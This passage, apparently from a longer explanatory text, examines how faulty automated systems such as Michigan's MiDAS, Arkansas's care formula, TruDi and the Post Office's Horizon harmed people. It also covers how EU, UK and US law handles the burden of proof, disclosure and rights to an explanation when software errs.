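In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find and punish benefit fraud. In 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in an *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. MiDAS compared people's benefits with the wages their employers reported and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures seemed to conflict. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days, or 14 by post, was found guilty of intentional fraud by default. So was anyone who ticked certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they also said they hadn't intended to mislead. The penalty was usually four times the overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

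If an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income. One claimant's notice put her wages at exactly $733.45 in every week from April to June 2014. The agency demanded 13 × $362 = $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824. (She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so even this case isn't simple.)

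The data also had problems. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, reports that appeal judges were noticing them by spring 2014. One claimant had faxed in a form, which went into a filing system that MiDAS couldn't read. The agency couldn't re-create some decisions from its older computer system.

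Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. It then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had decided | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
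| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier stage, when the agency had reversed 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases it reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The table doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate. The computer may have referred stronger cases to them. The court also found that staff could decide cases by following the same decision trees as MiDAS, and staff who applied the faulty rule by hand would hardly be an independent check.

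A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. Someone overpaid $1,000 would have owed that amount anyway, so the fault caused only the $4,000 penalty added by the false finding.

The judge saw strong evidence that the procedures were unfair but refused to let about 67,000 people sue together, partly because the defects had affected them differently. Some never received a notice, some received a confusing one, and only some had their wages spread over the wrong weeks. In a later appeal by two supervisors, a federal court noted that the state took money from the four remaining plaintiffs only months or years after finding fraud, following notices and a chance to appeal (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, reproduced by FindLaw). The court held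 that the supervisors had broken no clearly established law.

The review led to about 44,000 reversals and $20.8 million in refunds. A separate $20 million settlement won final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). It covers roughly 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). That is far fewer than the number of reversals because the settlement is limited to people who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, 2023).

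### Arkansas: a mistake found in the witness box

In January 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to set the weekly hours of home care for about 8,000 elderly and disabled people. Nurses had previously set the hours. The formula sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. By May, the state had cut the hours of 47% of the people, about 4,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*.

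Most of those cuts can't simply be attributed to a bug, because the new policy would have lowered many people's hours even with perfect code. But The Markup (2020) reports that the software supplier also made coding mistakes, failing to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The company accepted responsibility for the cerebral palsy mistake. The formula's designer, Brant Fries, denied that leaving out diabetes was an error, since New York used the same version, but estimated that the omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries.

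The error came to light during a federal trial in October 2016. One plaintiff was Ethel Jacobs, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose care the state wanted to cut from 46 hours a week to 35. A lawyer asked Fries to work out Jacobs's group from her assessment, and his answer didn't match the state's. The state's lawyers then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. A tester could have made the same comparison between two implementations before the state cut anyone's hours. State officials had testified that they didn't understand the formula and knew of nobody in their department who could explain it.

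Jacobs's case also shows how a wrong output can leave the outcome unchanged. The software produced the wrong number for her, but Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that appeals and a court order had put the cut on hold, so she seems to have kept her 46 hours. People who hadn't appealed in time didn't have this protection.

The federal judge ruled that the state hadn't adequately explained the cut to Jacobs, who died 11 days later, aged 90. In May 2018, a state judge banned the formula because the public hadn't received proper notice of it, as the Associated Press (2018) reported. Neither ruling was about the coding mistakes or required anyone to find the people whose hours they had changed. Officials discussed compensating people affected by the cerebral palsy mistake, but there seems to be no public count of who received anything.

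Rerunning the stored assessments through corrected software could have identified them. It couldn't have shown whether each group's hours were right, because the state had, by its own admission, lost the data it used to set them.

### TruDi: more reports, no answer yet

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports of malfunction or injury in the about three years before the change and at least 100 since. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most allegedly after the system gave the wrong position for an instrument inside the head. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

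Reports rose from under three a year to about 25, but that doesn't show that the AI caused anything. FDA reports are unconfirmed, may be incomplete and aren't meant to establish causes. They also don't include the number of operations that went well. If surgeons had used TruDi 8,000 times before the change and 100,000 times after it, the rate would be one report per 1,000 operations in both periods.

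Integra LifeSciences, which bought the product in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. That is a fair description, but such reports can't provide evidence of causation, so the lack of it in them doesn't clear the device.

According to a company post, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plans a path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports concern the position of instruments. That could be the job of another part of the system, so an inquiry would first have to establish whether the new code affected the displayed position at all. It would then need:

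1. The number of operations with each software version, and the number of reports from each, to compare rates.
2. The logs of the disputed operations, with the sensor data, the software version and what the screen showed.
3. Scans that show where the injury was, to compare with the displayed position.
4. Reruns of the same sensor data through the software with and without the AI.
5. Evidence that the surgeon relied on the screen at that moment.

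If the rate of reports per operation had tripled, the formula for the lower bound would give 67%, but that figure would be valid only if the two periods were otherwise alike. Surgeons may have taken on harder cases or become more willing to report problems. The reruns in step 4 avoid that difficulty and could show that the AI moved the instrument on the screen, but they couldn't show that the surgeon would otherwise have missed the artery.

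Futurism reports that one lawsuit also alleges the maker set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. The company denies the suits' allegations. Even if the allegation about the accuracy goal is true, it is evidence about how carefully the company built the product, not about what happened in either operation.

### Reviewing complaints or redoing every decision

An organisation that has found a fault can review cases only when people complain, or it can redo every decision the fault affected. Waiting for complaints costs less at first, but it helps only people who suspect a mistake. In Michigan, people had appealed 4,955 of the fraud findings, about 7% of the total. About 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed turned out to be wrong. In Arkansas, a Legal Aid lawyer said that at one point only 9 of 196 appeals had succeeded. Someone appealing a number that a system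 calculated can hardly point to a coding mistake that the state itself hasn't noticed.

Choosing which cases to redo is also risky. Michigan's agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings came from what the people suing called auto-adjudication, but in a later review it described 64% of the cases covered as resolved by computer, evidently using a different definition. The agency reviewed everything, so the definition didn't determine who got their money back.

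The lender can redo all 200 applications the fault touched in seconds and identify the 30 people whose outcomes it changed. Reviewers then only need to find out what each of the 30 lost. Where records are missing, applying one rule to a whole category of cases may be the only fair choice. Michigan's reviewers overturned every fraud finding that rested on a person's failure to answer the questionnaire, without asking which of those people might have been guilty.

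Redoing a decision works less well when chance is involved. Of 100 people in the position of the applicant with the 36% bound, 59 would be refused with the fault and 38 without it. A fresh decision without the fault would again refuse about 38% of those 59 people, who might reasonably object to leaving the outcome to chance a second time. The lender could approve all 59, which would be generous to any who would have been refused anyway. It could also pay each of them 36% of the loss, for a total of about 21 full losses, which matches the number of extra refusals. If it pays only those who can show that the fault was probably to blame, and nobody has evidence beyond the rerun counts, it may pay nothing.

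## Proving a fault to a court or regulator

Mara may be right about the unit mistake and still lose in court, because the lender holds the code and the records. The result depends partly on who has the *burden of proof*, since that side loses if the judge can't tell what happened. It also depends on *disclosure*, the rules that make one side hand documents to the other. Someone who has to prove a fault without seeing the documents will usually lose, whether or not the fault existed. In Britain, this happened to hundreds of people who ran post offices.

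### Horizon and the missing money

Around 2000, the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu later ran. It was ordinary software with no machine learning. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's ruling in a case that 555 subpostmasters brought, describes how it worked. Every four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count fell short, the subpostmaster couldn't open the branch for the next period without paying the difference or, for sums above £150, asking for time to pay. Horizon's designers deliberately gave it no button for disputing a figure, so subpostmasters had to ring a helpline.

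A fault from July 2000 shows how hard it was to explain a discrepancy from inside a branch. A subpostmaster moved £5,590 and £3,660 from one counter to two others while the first counter was switching to a new accounting period. Horizon recorded the cash as leaving in period 18 and arriving in period 17. The branch's receipts and payments then differed by £18,500, twice the £9,250 she had moved. She could say when the problem started, but she needed Fujitsu to find out how the program had dated the transfers. The Post Office argued that the errors in the two periods cancelled out, but Fraser still counted this as a bug that could affect branch accounts.

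The Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters over such shortfalls. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted because of Horizon.

### How the presumption worked

Until 2000, anyone using computer records as evidence in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, thought this rule served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that this in effect moved the burden of proof to the defendant.

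In a Horizon prosecution, it worked like this:

1. The Post Office produced Horizon's figure for the missing money.
2. The court presumed that Horizon was working, so the Post Office didn't have to prove it.
3. The subpostmaster could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault.
4. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's error records, which the subpostmaster didn't have.

According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster couldn't have noticed and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The Post Office had also supported the change in the law when the Law Commission asked for views.

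Most computers work most of the time, so the presumption may sound reasonable, but a prosecution starts with a shortfall, and the court needs to know how often shortfalls are false. Suppose that, in every 100,000 branch accounts, theft causes 20 shortfalls and bugs cause 10 false ones. Horizon is then right about 99.99% of accounts, but a third of the shortfalls are false. In the 2019 trial, the Post Office's lawyers suggested that lightning was more likely to hit a subpostmaster than a Horizon bug was to cause a loss in their branch. Fraser disagreed, and even if the lawyers had been right, their comparison would not have shown how likely a shortfall was to be false.

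Sources disagree about how much the presumption itself contributed. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says that apparently nobody invoked it in the Horizon cases, while Solicitors Journal says the Post Office used it successfully to get convictions. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. The presumption and these failures could both have contributed. A subpostmaster with the error records could have rebutted the presumption, and without the presumption the Post Office would have had to offer evidence about Horizon that a defence lawyer could question.

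### What the error logs proved

The 2019 case relied heavily on two kinds of Fujitsu records. PEAKs described individual incidents, and the Known Error Log described recurring problems and what to do about them. Fujitsu at first said, through the Post Office, that the log contained nothing relevant to bugs. Fraser called the two sets of records "a very good means of getting at the truth", partly because Fujitsu's staff had written them without expecting outsiders to read them. In February 2006, for example, an employee wrote that one problem had "been around for years" and affected several branches most weeks. In some cases, visiting engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had seen a problem happen and ruled out user error, but Fujitsu still blamed the user.

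Fraser compared these records with the testimony of subpostmasters and Fujitsu staff and with two expert reports. Even the Post Office's expert agreed there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies. Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that there had been a material risk of it or its successor causing shortfalls between 2000 and 2017. The version in use by 2019 was much better, but he refused to treat that as evidence about the earlier ones.

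Fujitsu told the Post Office that it no longer had earlier versions of the log's entries, then admitted after the trial that it did. About 5,000 emerged too late for the judgment. Some Fujitsu staff could also change branch data remotely, and for years the company kept poor records of how they used that power. A branch's accounts could therefore have changed without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

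The judgment established that Horizon had faults and that they had affected branch accounts, but it did not decide whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's loss. Parliament avoided that question for most of the convictions by quashing them through a special law in 2024. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received over £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

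The question has come up again with Capture, an older accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office is opposing appeals against convictions from that time. Its chairman says it isn't clear how far the prosecutions relied on Capture, and that there seems to be other evidence against the defendants. That is a legitimate question about causation, but the Post Office is badly placed to raise it. A government advisory board calls its conflict of interest "blatant". The independent commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice has already referred two Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal.

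### Reform in England and Wales

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption, with responses due by 15 April. In September 2026 the government still listed the call for evidence only as closed, with no new rule, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

The main argument for reform is that the presumption rests on a mistake about computers. Solicitors Journal cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who says the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or the operator's fault. A silent failure is not obvious to the operator, nor is it the operator's fault. The accused also usually has much less access to the system than the person relying on it.

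Courts could require anyone relying on disputed software to hand over its error log and list of changes, without bringing back the old requirement to prove that the computer worked. Fujitsu already had an error log, so disclosing it would have been a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong conviction. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* makes two fair points against changing the presumption that computers work correctly: having to prove that every device works could slow down cases, including prosecutions for fraud and rape, and the change wouldn't stop a party from misleading the court.

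A reform would also need a clear scope. The Expert Witness Institute (2025) reports that the Ministry wants it to cover evidence that software, including AI, generates, but not evidence that a device records. A text message is recorded evidence and a shortfall calculated by Horizon is generated evidence, but a phone's estimate of its own location is harder to classify.

Disclosure may soon depend on AI too. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced plans in July 2026 to let police use AI to review and summarise evidence. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that a system searching millions of documents for words such as "fraud" could miss an ordinary-looking email that helps the defence. In a case like Horizon's, such a system might miss the error report.

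### Houston: a score nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a secret formula. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains that the software company SAS compared the growth in students' test scores with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest rating, so scores of −2.01 and −1.99 got different ratings although the difference between them meant nothing. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective.

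SAS treated its code and method as trade secrets and did not show them even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than an ordinary teacher, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

The district also refused to correct individual scores, because changing one would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's. For example, suppose three teachers' students improve by 10, 8 and 6 points. The average is 8, so the teachers score +2, 0 and −2. If the 10 should have been 4, the average falls to 6 and the scores become −2, +2 and 0, so correcting the first teacher's score raises the other two. In a real district, one correction would usually move the other scores very little, but even a hundredth of a point could change a rating. A teacher therefore couldn't be sure of her own score without checking the data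 behind all of them.

The nine teachers and their union relied on the constitutional right to due process, which limits how the government may take away someone's job. The Houston judge compared their case with that of two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because a laboratory had destroyed them. An appeals court had found this unfair. The judge held that the teachers likewise needed a meaningful way to check their scores. SAS could keep its secrets, but if the scores had to stay secret, the district should stop using them for decisions about teachers' jobs.

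The court let the teachers' claim about checking their scores go to trial without finally deciding it. It rejected their other claims, including that the formula was an irrational way to judge teaching. The constitution allows the government to use crude methods. The teachers could therefore object that they had no way to find a mistake like Mara's, but not that the policy itself was bad, like the one applied to Ines. The ruling also concerned a public employer, so it wouldn't help someone refused a loan by a private American lender.

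Education Week (2017) reported that the case ended in a settlement that October. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs. No court decided whether any teacher's score was wrong.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further in easing the burden of proof, at least for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

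An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the court can help with the rest. Suppose a surgical navigation system sold in 2027 shows an instrument in the wrong place and the surgeon damages an artery. The patient's claim might proceed as follows:

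1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a scan of the injury and the surgeon's account of what the screen showed.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the logs, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
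3. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the patient shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what she cannot prove is likely.
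6. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

The fifth step matters most for AI. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove causation. "Likely" has no fixed percentage, so it's unclear whether a lower bound of 36%, as in the earlier rerun example, would be enough.

The third step may not help if the manufacturer never kept a log, because it has to disclose only evidence that it has. It can argue that it withheld nothing, and the patient would then have to rely on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. The AI Act's logging duties should help eventually, but they don't apply yet.

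The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy aren't grounds for a claim on their own, so the directive excludes almost everything that happened to Mara. The European Commission proposed another directive to make claims over harm from AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

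### Rights to an explanation

Mara's best tools are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" if the organisation makes certain important decisions about them by computer alone.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how the assessor had actually used her data. The assessor could not meet this duty just by sending her a complicated formula, but might meet it by telling her how far different data about her would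 have changed the result.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

In 2023, the same court held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling weakens an argument that a lender might make, that the computer did not decide alone because a loan officer made the decision. It helps Mara that her officer usually follows the cutoff, but a note showing that the officer had considered her case independently would hurt her argument.

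Article 86 of the AI Act gives people significantly affected by a high-risk system's output the right to ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the computer didn't decide alone. For credit scoring, it is safest to assume that the right applies from 2 December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them were postponed. Article 86 itself was not postponed, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026. Whichever date is right, the lender might say that a formula with three trained numbers is too simple to count as AI.

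### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

These European rules help people obtain evidence. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would govern when US federal courts can admit machine output as evidence. Under the existing Rule 702, experts must show that their testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The proposed rule, as quoted by Law360, would apply the same requirements to machine output offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. It would exempt basic scientific instruments.

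It is meant to close a gap in the rules of evidence. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The officer isn't an expert, and no rule squarely prevents this testimony.

The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence isn't in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing court rules sent it back for further study in June 2026, after six months of public comment. It also reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, read literally, "machine-generated" evidence would include a computer printout. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes a meeting on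 15 October at which experts still struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Horizon is a good test of any such definition. It was ordinary software, so a rule limited to AI might have missed it, even though the courts needed evidence of its reliability as much as they would for an AI system.

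Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposed Ontario rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system behind their evidence, the prompts they gave it and how its makers trained it. The province's attorney general has not yet approved the rules.

### What Mara can demand

Suppose Mara lives in the EU and has only her refusal letter, with the score of 550.

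| What she can ask for | From whom | What it could give her | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of her data | The lender and the payroll company | "Yearly income: 4,000" from one and "4,000, monthly" from the other | One of them may have deleted the data |
| An explanation of the score | The lender | How her score would change with an income of 48,000 | The lender may say that the officer decided |
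| Correction of her income | The lender | An accurate file | It doesn't give her the loan |
| An investigation | The data protection authority | Access to records she can't see | The authority can't award her compensation |
| Compensation for a defective product | The maker of the software | Nothing | Her loss is only financial |
| Compensation for misuse of her data | The lender | Her extra borrowing costs | She has to prove the breach, the loss and the link between them |

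She should start by requesting a copy of her data, which is normally free and due within a month. It would show her the mistake but nothing about the formula. She could then ask what her score would have been with the correct income. The answer, 660, would be strong evidence that she was refused the loan because of the mistake.

From 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive also lets her ask for a person to explain a lender's automated assessment of her creditworthiness and review the decision. This may get her the loan faster than a lawsuit would.

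If she sues for compensation under the GDPR, she can't rely on the product directive's presumptions of defect and causation. The lender might say that the officer would have refused her anyway, and she would need the officer's other decisions to rebut that. She may never see them, since they concern other people. National disclosure rules would determine how much of that evidence the lender has to produce.

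Tomas and Ines would have a harder time. An explanation could reveal the penalty for leaving the telephone field empty, but Tomas's data are correct, so he has nothing to rectify. Ines's recorded income is also correct under the lender's definition. Both would have to challenge the lender's reasons for its decision, and a court may allow a lender to decide for bad reasons.

### Trade secrets, cost and unfounded claims

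Companies object, with some reason, that disclosure can expose trade secrets. If the lender published its penalty for leaving the telephone number blank, fraudsters would fill it in. But a judge or a neutral expert can examine the penalty in private, and many faults can be proved without revealing any secret. To prove hers, Mara needs only her own income figure and two scores.

Cost is the harder problem. If Mara borrowed the 12,000 elsewhere for three years at 14% interest instead of 8%, with equal monthly payments, she would pay about 1,230 more. A technical expert charging 200 an hour would use that up in just over six hours. Few individuals could match the Post Office, which spent more than £100 million resisting the subpostmasters' case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Joining claims helps, because one expert can examine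 the same fault for everyone. If the 26 people wrongly refused in the earlier example had each lost as much as Mara, their combined loss would be about 32,000. A regulator can also investigate without any of them paying for an expert.

Making faults easier to prove could also encourage unfounded claims. Most refused applicants weren't harmed by a bug, and even a careful company can't prove that its software has no faults. A presumption against the company could repeat the mistake in the Horizon cases by asking one side for proof it cannot produce. The EU directive reduces this risk by requiring claimants to show that their claim is plausible before the company has to disclose evidence. If a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it only if the claimant provides evidence that it is likely. The company can also choose what to record, which the subpostmasters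 could not. If the lender kept Mara's original payroll message and the code that read it, it could test her complaint in minutes, and it could test an unfounded complaint the same way.
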